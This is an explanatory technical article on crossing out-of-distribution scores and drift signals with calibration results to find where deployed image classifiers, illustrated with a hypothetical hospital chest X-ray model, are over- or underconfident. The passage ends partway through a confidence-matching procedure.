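# Using out-of-distribution scores and drift signals to find where deployed vision models are over- or underconfident

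## Confidence, calibration, out-of-distribution scores and drift

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for its answer. The classifier is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right. A radiologist can then rely on the probabilities when deciding which scan to open first. Developers normally check calibration before release, on labelled images that resemble the training images. After release, the images change and labels become scarce, and the classifier can become poorly calibrated in some conditions of use but not others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores and drift signals are still available then because they need no labels. An OOD score measures how unlike the reference data one image is, while a drift signal measures whether a whole batch or stream of images differs from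 a reference set. Engineers can compare either with calibration results to look for the conditions in which a model is overconfident or underconfident.

A hypothetical hospital group uses a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "diseased" and "no finding". The developers trained it on images from one hospital, but four hospitals now use it, with different scanners and patients. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on the same two classes across two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which differ in scanners, patient population and how common disease is.

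### From raw outputs to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one real number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat p = \max_c p_c.$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, $\hat p$. If an X-ray gets a logit of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "no finding", the confidence is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88. With two classes, the confidence can't fall below 0.5.

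This formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time. Training pushes confidence to match accuracy only while the network still makes mistakes on the training images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once the network classifies nearly all training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, so large networks tend to end up overconfident.

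### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition that, for every value $p$, predictions with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this at each exact value with finitely many images, so the usual procedure sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares two averages in each bin. Suppose the developers run the X-ray classifier on 1,000 labelled images and get this:

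| Confidence range | X-rays | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.91 | −0.06 |

The calibration gap is accuracy minus mean confidence, so it is negative when the model is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. This classifier's points would start slightly above the diagonal and end below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, which matters here because the bin with the most predictions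 is also the most overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the table, the ECE is 0.0445, or about 4.5%. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so it measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. The signed gap over all 1,000 X-rays does show direction. Accuracy is 0.809 and mean confidence is 0.8355, so the gap is −0.0265. It is smaller in magnitude than the ECE because the two underconfident bins offset part of the overconfidence. Roschewitz and colleagues stress that ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compute it separately for each hospital.

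Guo and colleagues found ECE mostly between 4% and 10% across their image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer design but had a higher ECE, 16.5% against 4.9%.

Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

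A $T$ above 1 lowers all confidences and a $T$ below 1 raises them. For the X-ray with logits 2 and 0, the confidence goes from 0.88 to 0.73 at $T=2$, and to 0.98 at $T=0.5$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the prediction and the accuracy stay the same. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a validation set. On the 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

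That result depends on the validation and test images coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. That assumption doesn't hold across the four hospitals. A single $T$ also moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't lower confidences at a hospital where they are too high while raising them at another where they are too low.

### Scores for a single image

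If miscalibration starts where images differ from the training images, a measure of that difference could help find it. OOD scores measure this difference for each image. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides them into scores that use the model's outputs and scores that use its features, which are the numbers an inner layer produces for each image. Another family of scores applies a separate network to the image itself. In the table below, $h(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and a higher score always means a less familiar image (several of the original papers use the opposite sign).

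| Score | Formula | What goes in | Derived from the model's confidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | $1 - \hat p$ | the confidence | Yes, it is the confidence reversed |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | the logits | Partly: same logits, different summary |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$ | features, class averages | No |
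| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$, with $u = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$ | features, stored training features | No |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$ | pixels, a separate network | No |

**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The confidence value itself can be misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The ranking was still informative, because the digit had the higher confidence in about 90% of random pairs of one real digit and one noise image. This score is limited for finding miscalibration because two X-rays with the same confidence always get the same score, so it can't separate reliable predictions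 from unreliable ones at a given confidence.

**Energy.** The energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 10 to both logits of an X-ray lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the confidence unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Training on familiar images tends to lower their energy. In the paper's illustration, a familiar photograph had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar picture of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images pass, 51% of unfamiliar images also passed with confidence and 33% with energy. The improvement was smaller on another measure, the share of correctly ranked pairs, which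 rose from 90.9% to 91.9% overall and fell on two of the six sets.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an image by its features instead of the model's final outputs. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around those averages. A new image's score is its squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that spread so that a deviation counts for more in directions where training images vary little. In a test with ordinary photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the plain distance rejected 55% of the house numbers while passing 95% of the photographs, compared with 32% for confidence. Most of the gain over confidence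 came from two refinements, combining several layers and slightly altering the test image before scoring it, which raised the rejection rate to 96%.

**Nearest-neighbour distance.** The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption, found that it failed, and dropped it. Its method scales every feature vector to length one, stores the vectors of the training images, and measures how far a new image lies from its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour ($k=50$ for a ten-class task). On average it let through 29% of unfamiliar images, against 38% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers (9% against 28%) but worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). Which score works better depends on how the new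 images differ from the training images, and a hospital doesn't know that in advance.

Setting the threshold for such a score requires only familiar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes computing the distance for each of the $n$ reference images, sorting the distances, and putting the cut-off at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule flags one reference image in twenty by construction, so one should expect a small share of X-rays at a new hospital to be flagged even if nothing has changed.

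**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. If trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Denouden, Salay and colleagues trained each autoencoder on images of one handwritten digit. With the reconstruction error threshold set to pass 95% of the familiar digit, 0.4% of the other digits also passed when the familiar digit was 1, and 99.8% when it was 8. They attribute this to unfamiliar images that are far from all training images but close to what the narrow layer can express, so the network still rebuilds them well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, cites the same weakness as the reason not to treat reconstruction error as a calibrated probability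 that an input is abnormal.

The "No" entries in the table need a qualification, because feature distances usually rely on the classifier's own inner layers. If those layers respond weakly to scanner grain, grainy X-rays will have features similar to those of ordinary ones, and their distances will be too small to flag them. An autoencoder avoids this dependence, but it may react to a hospital logo in the corner that has no effect on the classification. Researchers disagree about whether any of these scores measures the risk of error or only how different an image is from the training data.

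### Signals for a stream

A single odd X-ray is little evidence that a hospital's images have changed as a group. Drift signals compare a reference set, such as last year's X-rays from the home hospital, with a window of recent images, such as this week's from a new one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats this comparison as a statistical two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution, and a small p-value is evidence against it. Images have too many pixels for such tests to work well on them directly, so the procedure first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as features or the classifier's output probabilities, and tests those.

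The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one number at a time. It takes the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves,

$$Z = \sup_z \bigl|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|.$$

If 40% of the reference X-rays and 55% of this week's have a confidence below 0.9, and the curves are nowhere further apart, then $Z$ is 0.15. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 features, at least one p-value must be at or below $0.05/32$, about 0.0016, to signal drift. Testing features one at a time can still miss a change in how they vary together, which maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect. MMD compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and its p-value is calculated by shuffling the images between the sets many times.

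Another way to detect drift is to train a new classifier to tell reference images from recent ones, using half of each set, and test it on the other half. If it does no better than chance, the test has detected no difference. If it does better, the images it assigns most confidently to the recent set show what the change looks like. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling those images and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, which used simulated shifts, two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier detected shift best overall.

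A small p-value doesn't mean a large change, because with enough images a test will flag differences too small to matter. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a page in the documentation of a software library for checking datasets, describes a reconstruction-error test that is designed to limit this. The test counts a batch as at most 75 images, however many it contains, so the average has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations before the test flags drift.

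A model's uncertainty can also signal drift. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* gives an example with an object detector for everyday photographs. It computes the entropy of each detection's class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class dominates and high when the probability is spread out. It uses the distance between two sets of everyday photographs as the baseline for normal variation. The distance was 0.20 times that baseline for a held-out set of everyday photographs and 3.43 times for drone images of open water.

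So the detector was less confident on the drone images. But the example has no labels, so it can't show whether accuracy fell more than confidence, which would make the detector overconfident over water, or less, which would make it underconfident. According to DataEval, this type of signal also misses any shift where the model stays certain but is wrong, which is the worst case of overconfidence.

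An OOD score describes a single X-ray, while a drift signal describes a whole one-week window, so every X-ray in that week shares the same drift signal. A week can pass the drift test even if it includes a few very unusual images, and it can fail when each image is ordinary on its own.

### What can change

The word "drift" covers changes with quite different consequences for calibration. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its true label.

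Under **covariate shift**, the mix of images $P(X)$ changes while the relation of image to label $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy a portable scanner that makes grainier images, while what counts as pneumonia doesn't change. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daylight images and then used in heavy fog, and describes the model's decision boundaries as still correct in such cases. That seems too generous, because there is no particular reason to expect a boundary fitted with hardly any foggy images to be right in fog, and even less reason to expect the model's confidences to be right there.

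Under **label shift**, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while the appearance of each class $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose the X-ray classifier is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where half of the X-rays show disease, and is then adopted by a screening clinic where one in ten does. At the hospital, X-rays labelled "diseased" with confidence 0.80 were diseased and healthy in the ratio 4 to 1. At the clinic, diseased patients are one fifth as common and healthy ones 1.8 times as common, so the ratio becomes 0.8 to 1.8. Only 31% of these X-rays now show disease, a calibration gap of −0.49. For X-rays labelled "no finding" with confidence 0.80, accuracy rises to 97%, a gap of +0.17. The model is now badly overconfident when it answers "diseased" and underconfident when it answers "no finding". Individual X-rays look the same as those at the hospital, so OOD scores are unlikely to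 reveal the shift, though a drift test on the outputs could detect that the model predicts "diseased" less often.

The relation $P(Y \mid X)$ can also change by itself, which engineers often call **concept drift**. For example, a hospital might revise its reading rules so that healed rib fractures that used to count as "diseased" now count as "no finding". If $P(X)$ hasn't changed, the distributions of the features, the logits and any score that depends on them haven't changed either, so no drift test on images or outputs can detect the new rules.

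Real changes tend to combine these kinds of shift. The X-ray shift that Roschewitz and colleagues studied involves scanner, population and disease frequency. At the hospital group, the portable scanner, the screening clinic and the revised reading rules may each make the model over- or underconfident by a different amount, but the group's monthly report contains one ECE for all four sites. Which groups of images have a calibration gap that this average hides, and can an OOD score or a drift signal identify them?

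## Crossing an indicator with calibration results, step by step

The hospital group can find the gaps that a single average hides by labeling a sample of X-rays from all four sites, sorting them into bins by confidence and OOD score, and measuring the calibration gap in each bin. Most of the steps are the same for OOD scores and drift signals, and *indicator* refers to either one.

### Logging every prediction

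For each X-ray, the software should save the predicted class, the confidence, the OOD score, the model version and any available metadata, such as the site, scanner, date and patient's age. The version matters because retraining changes the model's features, so feature distances from before and after an update aren't comparable. In an example from the documentation of Seldon, a company that makes software for running models, a classifier of small photographs runs alongside an outlier detector and a drift detector that receives batches of 20.

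The metadata limits which contexts (describable conditions of use) analysts can identify later. If nobody records that an X-ray came from a portable scanner, no analysis of the log can connect a calibration gap to that scanner. DataEval's *Acting on Results* recommends making systematic differences between conditions, such as day and night or two sensors, visible in the metadata.

### Labelling an audit sample

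The log contains no true labels, so radiologists have to supply them for an audit sample of X-rays from actual use. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the X-rays the model was unsure about underrepresents errors among confident predictions. Those errors matter most for finding overconfidence.

Random selection makes it possible to estimate the model's overall accuracy from a labelled sample. Suppose radiologists label 5% of the X-rays and find that the model got 80% of them right. From the labels alone, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, because the model could have got all the unlabelled X-rays wrong or all of them right. Both extremes are very improbable if the labelled X-rays were chosen at random.

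The draw doesn't have to use the same rate everywhere. Choi and colleagues sort a model's outputs into strata by confidence, sample at random within each stratum, and estimate accuracy as

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the stratum's share of all outputs and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy among its labelled outputs. This works even if the confidences are badly calibrated, because they only serve to sort the outputs. The experiments used language and multimodal models answering multiple-choice questions, but nothing in the formula depends on the kind of model. With 200 labels, the typical error in one model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each got labels in proportion to its size. For vision models, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation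 through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, also got more precise accuracy estimates from stratified samples than from simple random ones, with efficiency gains of up to tenfold.

These results concern overall accuracy, but the hospital group wants to measure the calibration gap within each group of images. If 2% of its X-rays are extremely unfamiliar, a proportional sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them, which is little data for measuring that gap. It makes sense to oversample such rare groups and use the weights $\pi_j$ whenever an overall figure is needed.

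### Fixing the cut-points and forming cells

Before anyone looks at the labels, the analysts should choose the OOD scores that separate "familiar" from "middle" and "middle" from "unfamiliar". Otherwise they can move the boundaries until a gap appears or disappears. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) gives an example of how much grouping can matter. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check of medical risk models, sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares expected with observed events. On a cohort of 70,000 patients, whether the model passed depended on the number of groups.

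A cell is a group of predictions that share a range of confidence, a range of the indicator and, where known, a context. The definition must include confidence because the gap usually varies with it. If unfamiliar X-rays tend to have low confidence, and low-confidence predictions tend to be underconfident, then unfamiliar X-rays will look underconfident even if unfamiliarity makes no difference.

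*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) divided predictions into 15 ranges of confidence and each of those into 10 ranges of closeness to other images, making 150 cells. With 25,000 test photographs, each cell held about 167. In an audit of 3,000 X-rays, the same grid would leave 20 per cell, so the hospital group needs fewer, wider cells.

Wide cells also limit the damage from bad records. Ebrahim simulated data in which ten records in a thousand had an exaggerated input value, as a typing error might cause. A test that weighs each record individually raised false alarms 63% of the time instead of 5%. Ebrahim's grouped test, with ten groups, raised them less than 10% of the time.

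### Measuring the gap in each cell

These numbers are invented for illustration. The hospital group audits 3,000 X-rays from a single confidence range, all with confidence close to 0.80. The fixed cut-points happen to split them into three groups of 1,000.

| OOD score | Audited X-rays | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (familiar) | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
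| Middle | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| High (unfamiliar) | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| All | 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

When the model reports 80% confidence, a radiologist should expect a 20% chance of error, but the actual chance is 28% on an unfamiliar X-ray and 12% on a familiar one. These two gaps have opposite signs and equal weight, so they cancel and the model looks perfectly calibrated overall. The ECE is 0, and temperature scaling would change nothing because accuracy already equals mean confidence.

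Opposite errors can also cancel because a confidence bin is too wide. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the scores in a bin are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5. The bin's average score is also 0.5, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is off by 0.15. Narrower bins fix this by separating the two scores, but they can't separate the familiar X-rays from the unfamiliar ones, which have the same confidence.

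Separating overconfidence from underconfidence by confidence value alone does not help either. *V-ECE* (2026) divides a two-class model's calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. Both parts would be 0 for these X-rays, because average accuracy across all predictions with a confidence of 0.80 is also 0.80. If the analysts calculate the two parts over the three cells instead, each is 0.027 and the total is 0.053.

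### Proximity-informed ECE

Xiong and colleagues turned this kind of total into a metric, proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE). They define an image's proximity $D$ as $e^{-\bar d}$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance in the model's features to its ten nearest neighbours in a validation set. Low proximity therefore corresponds to a high OOD score. With predicted class $\hat Y$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat p$,

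$$\mathrm{PIECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p, D}\Bigl[\bigl|P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p, D) - \hat p\bigr|\Bigr].$$

Unlike ECE, PIECE measures the gap between accuracy and confidence separately at each proximity before taking the absolute value. In the paper's example, a model gives every image a confidence of 0.7. Accuracy is 0.5 on the half of the images with low proximity and 0.9 on the half with high proximity. Average accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0. The gaps in the two groups are −0.2 and +0.2, so the PIECE is 0.2.

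PIECE can't be smaller than ECE. At a given confidence, write $g(D)$ for the calibration gap at proximity $D$. ECE uses the absolute value of the average gap, and PIECE uses the average of the absolute gaps:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[g(D)]\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[|g(D)|\bigr].$$

Positive and negative gaps can offset each other on the left side but not on the right. Averaging both sides over all confidences gives the result. The two metrics are equal only if no gaps of opposite sign cancel at any confidence. For example, two groups of equal size with gaps of −0.05 and −0.10 give 0.075 on both metrics.

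The proof doesn't rely on any property of proximity, so the inequality holds for any variable, including the Mahalanobis distance, the scanner type or a random number. A random number would leave the two metrics equal if data were unlimited, but with limited data it would seem to add information, because sampling noise gives every small cell a nonzero gap and taking absolute values keeps those gaps from cancelling.

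This makes published PIECE values harder to interpret. On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs with many rare classes, Xiong and colleagues report an ECE of 2.03% and a PIECE of 2.34% for a network after temperature scaling. Their 50,000 test images average about 333 per cell. In cells of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average absolute gap of about 1.7 percentage points at a confidence of 0.80, so the small difference between PIECE and ECE may be mostly noise.

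Xiong and colleagues also use the cells to correct confidences. They add only a fraction of the cell's gap, half by default, because gaps in small cells are unreliable. The confidence for an unfamiliar X-ray would go from 0.80 to 0.76. On iNaturalist, applying this binned correction on top of another recalibration method barely changed PIECE (1.63% before and 1.64% after). A smoother version, which estimates densities over confidence and proximity instead of counting in bins, lowered the PIECE of the temperature-scaled network from 2.34% to 1.43%.

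PIECE is unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It is mainly a way to compare models or corrections, and the table of signed gaps is more useful for deciding what to do at a hospital.

### Naming the context

A hospital can't easily act on knowing only that its model is overconfident on unfamiliar X-rays. The analysts need to know which X-rays these are, and the metadata may show it. DataEval has two functions for this. The first, *find_ood_predictors*, calculates the mutual information between each metadata field and the OOD flag, which measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about whether an image gets flagged. The second, *find_most_deviated_factors*, finds the field that deviates most from the reference set for each flagged image.

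According to DataEval, high mutual information shows correlation, not causation. Both functions also identify what distinguishes unfamiliar images, which may not be what makes the model overconfident on them, so a field could explain the OOD flag almost completely and still be unrelated to the calibration gap.

So the analysts have to compare gaps across contexts as well. Suppose the model's accuracy was 0.62 on 500 of the example's 1,000 unfamiliar X-rays, which came from a portable scanner, and 0.82 on the other 500. The gap of −0.08 then splits into −0.18 for the portable scanner and +0.02 for the rest. A warning on every unfamiliar X-ray would be unnecessary for half of them.

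The next step is to check the portable scanner's X-rays in the familiar and middle groups. If the model is just as overconfident on those, the OOD score adds nothing once the scanner is known. If the overconfidence appears only at high OOD scores, the hospital needs both the scanner field and the OOD score to identify the problem.

Anyone who searches enough metadata fields, by hand or automatically, will find a group that looks bad by chance, so a named context needs confirming on new labels. It also helps to decide beforehand what would be worth acting on. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues have a domain expert set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum change in performance before testing, to avoid repeated alarms about negligible shifts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025)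 also proposes choosing the minimum subgroup size in advance, on clinical grounds.

### When the mix of images changes

After the audit, the classifier keeps running and the log keeps growing, but mostly without labels. The log still shows what share of X-rays falls into each cell. If cell $k$ has a share $w_k$ and a gap $g_k$, the overall gap is

$$G = \sum_k w_k g_k.$$

Suppose the portable scanner becomes popular, and traffic drifts from equal thirds to 10% familiar, 30% middle and 60% unfamiliar. Accuracy inside each cell stays where it was, and so does mean confidence. Overall accuracy is now

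$$0.10 \times 0.88 + 0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.72 = 0.76,$$

and the overall gap is −0.04. The monthly report would show a well-calibrated model becoming overconfident, although the model is exactly as reliable on each kind of X-ray as before. There are simply too few underconfident predictions left to hide the overconfident ones. The average absolute gap over the cells, which is what PIECE measures, barely moves, from 0.053 to 0.056.

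The analysts could calculate the −0.04 from the old audit and the new shares without labelling any new X-rays. This works only if the cut-points stay fixed. If the software instead re-sorted each month's X-rays into equal thirds, every group would always hold a third of the traffic, and the shares would no longer show the drift. Worse, the "familiar" third would now consist mostly of X-rays that used to fall in the middle group. Its gap would seem to shrink from +0.08 to +0.024, and the middle third's gap would seem to go from 0 to −0.064, as if the model had changed.

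### When accuracy changes inside a cell

An overall gap of −0.04 can also arise without drift in traffic. Suppose the three groups keep their equal shares, but a software update makes the portable scanner blur fine detail, and accuracy on unfamiliar X-rays falls from 0.72 to 0.60. Overall accuracy is again 0.76. If the confidences and the OOD groups do not change, the log looks the same as before the update. Estimating the overall gap from the old gaps and the current shares then gives 0 instead of −0.04.

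The change in the overall gap has one part for each of these causes. With primes for the new values,

$$G' - G = \underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,g_k}_{\text{change of mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w'_k\,(g'_k - g_k)}_{\text{change within cells}}.$$

When traffic drifted, the change of mix was −0.04 and the change within cells was 0. After the scanner update, the change of mix was 0 and the whole change was within cells. Singh and colleagues split a change in a model's average loss in the same way, into a covariate-shift term and a term for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The new shares $w'_k$ can be computed from the log alone, but the new gaps $g'_k$ require new labels.

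How finely the cells divide the images determines which term a change falls under. In the example, half of the unfamiliar X-rays came from the portable scanner. If that rises to 90%, accuracy in the unfamiliar cell drops from 0.72 to 0.64, even if accuracy stays the same for each scanner. This counts as a change within a cell if the cells are based on the OOD score alone, but as a change of mix if they also separate the scanners, in which case it would be visible in the log without labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a decomposition that works with any summary of the inputs, but the meaning of each term depends on the summary. A fall in accuracy inside an OOD cell therefore doesn't prove that the relation between image and label has changed.

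Cai and colleagues also treat images that were rare or absent in training separately, because there's no earlier performance on such images to compare with. Audits have the same problem. The "unfamiliar" group has no upper limit, so X-rays far stranger than any in the audit are also given its gap of −0.08, though no labels support that figure for them. It would be better to put scores beyond the audited range in a separate cell and mark its gap as unknown.

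The three cases call for different responses. Cai and colleagues discuss a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard for the model to predict, they suggest reweighting the existing training data. If the same kinds of people have different chances of being employed in Maryland, fixing the model may require new labelled data or additional input variables. If Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia, the developers should collect examples of them.

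To notice changes within cells, the hospital group has to keep labelling. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, propose a chart for a steady flow of predictions with known outcomes. At each step, the analyst calculates how much more likely the outcomes are if the model is miscalibrated by a chosen amount than if it is calibrated. The logarithm of that ratio, $W_t$, goes into a running total that can't fall below zero:

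$$S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

The total tends to stay near zero while the model is calibrated and to climb once it isn't, until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm. In simulations with one labelled prediction per step, the chart ran for more than 200 steps on average before a false alarm. It took 38 steps to raise an alarm when the true odds were half the predicted odds, as with an accuracy of 0.67 at a confidence of 0.80. A gap of −0.08 is smaller and would take longer to detect, and a chart for a single cell can't detect it until enough labelled X-rays fall into that cell.

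For another test case, Franck and colleagues trained a network to tell vehicles from animals and recalibrated it, using no images of aeroplanes or birds in either step. Both then appeared in the stream partway through monitoring. No earlier labelled data included them, so only outcomes collected after they appeared could reveal the gap on aeroplanes and birds.

New labels should cover all the cells, because an overall figure can hide a change as well as an existing gap. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. A difference that small may not matter clinically, but it could hide a harmful drop in some subgroup of patients.

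### Using a drift signal instead

A drift signal has one value for a whole window of images, so the cells it defines are periods of time. For example, DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* takes 5,823 everyday photographs, adds random noise to the last 60%, and splits them in order into five windows of about 1,150. Four drift detectors compare the features of each window with those of a reference set, and all four flag only the last three windows. One detector measures the average distance to the nearest reference images and flags a window when that distance exceeds 18.6. The distances are 18.0 and 18.3 for the first two windows, then 20.1, 20.3 and 20.1.

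For the hospital group, such a result shows when the change happened and ranks the windows by how far they shifted, so radiologists can start labelling where the shift was largest. Small differences in rank mean little. In DataEval's example, the last two windows contain the same kind of noise, and the detectors rank them in different orders.

The flag also can't identify which images are affected. In DataEval's third window, it covers the first 41 photographs, which had no added noise, as well as the 1,103 that did. DataEval's guide recommends retraining the model when the detectors find drift, although neither this example nor the one with the drone images measures accuracy.

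To measure calibration, radiologists have to label a random sample of X-rays from the flagged windows, and another from unflagged windows for comparison. Suppose a flagged week has 5,000 X-rays, of which 500 come from a new portable scanner. If the gap is −0.20 for those 500 and 0 for the rest, the gap for the whole week is only −0.02, and a random sample of 200 would include about 20 X-rays from the new scanner. The radiologists would learn more by first sorting the week's X-rays by OOD score or scanner, then labelling 100 of the unusual ones and 100 of the others.

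## The case that unfamiliar inputs are where confidence goes wrong

Sorting a week's X-rays by OOD score before labelling them helps only if the score contains information about the model's errors that its confidence doesn't. The most optimistic view is that it does, for a reason that should apply to almost any classifier.

The training loss is computed only on training images, so it constrains the network's confidence only on those images and on similar ones, which get similar outputs. When a new X-ray resembles many labelled training images, the network's confidence reflects how often those images showed disease. Its confidence on an X-ray with few similar training images depends on how it extrapolates, and can still be high because the softmax turns any large difference between logits into high confidence.

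The view that confidence goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs depends on confidence falling less than accuracy as images get further from the training data, so that among predictions with the same confidence, the more distant ones are wrong more often. Accuracy would be expected to fall with distance, but that alone doesn't harm calibration, because confidence could fall by the same amount. If it did, knowing the distance as well as the confidence would add nothing.

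Xiong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical skin-cancer classifier trained on few dark-skinned patients. One such patient has a 40% risk of cancer, but the model is 98% confident that the patient does not have it. "No cancer" is right for 60% of patients with this risk, so the calibration gap is −0.38, and a doctor who relies on the model's confidence would probably send the patient home.

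### Matching images on confidence

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from a 2023 test by Xiong and colleagues of 504 trained classifiers from timm, a public model library. All of them sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Familiarity here means an image's proximity to its ten nearest neighbours, as in PIECE, measured in the features just before the logits.

A model is free of what they call proximity bias if, at every confidence $p$, accuracy is the same at any two proximities $d_1$ and $d_2$:

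$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p, D = d_1) = P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p = p, D = d_2).$$

Comparing the accuracy of familiar and unfamiliar images directly would not test this, because unfamiliar images also tend to have lower confidence. So the procedure pairs images by confidence first:

1. Sort the images by proximity into five groups of equal size, and keep only the highest and the lowest.
2. Draw 10,000 images at random from the high-proximity group, and find for each the low-proximity image with the most similar confidence. Discard the pair if the two confidences differ by more than 0.05.
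3. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the low-proximity group.
4. Merge all the high-proximity images into a set $B_H$ and all the low-proximity ones into a set $B_L$, which now have nearly the same average confidence.

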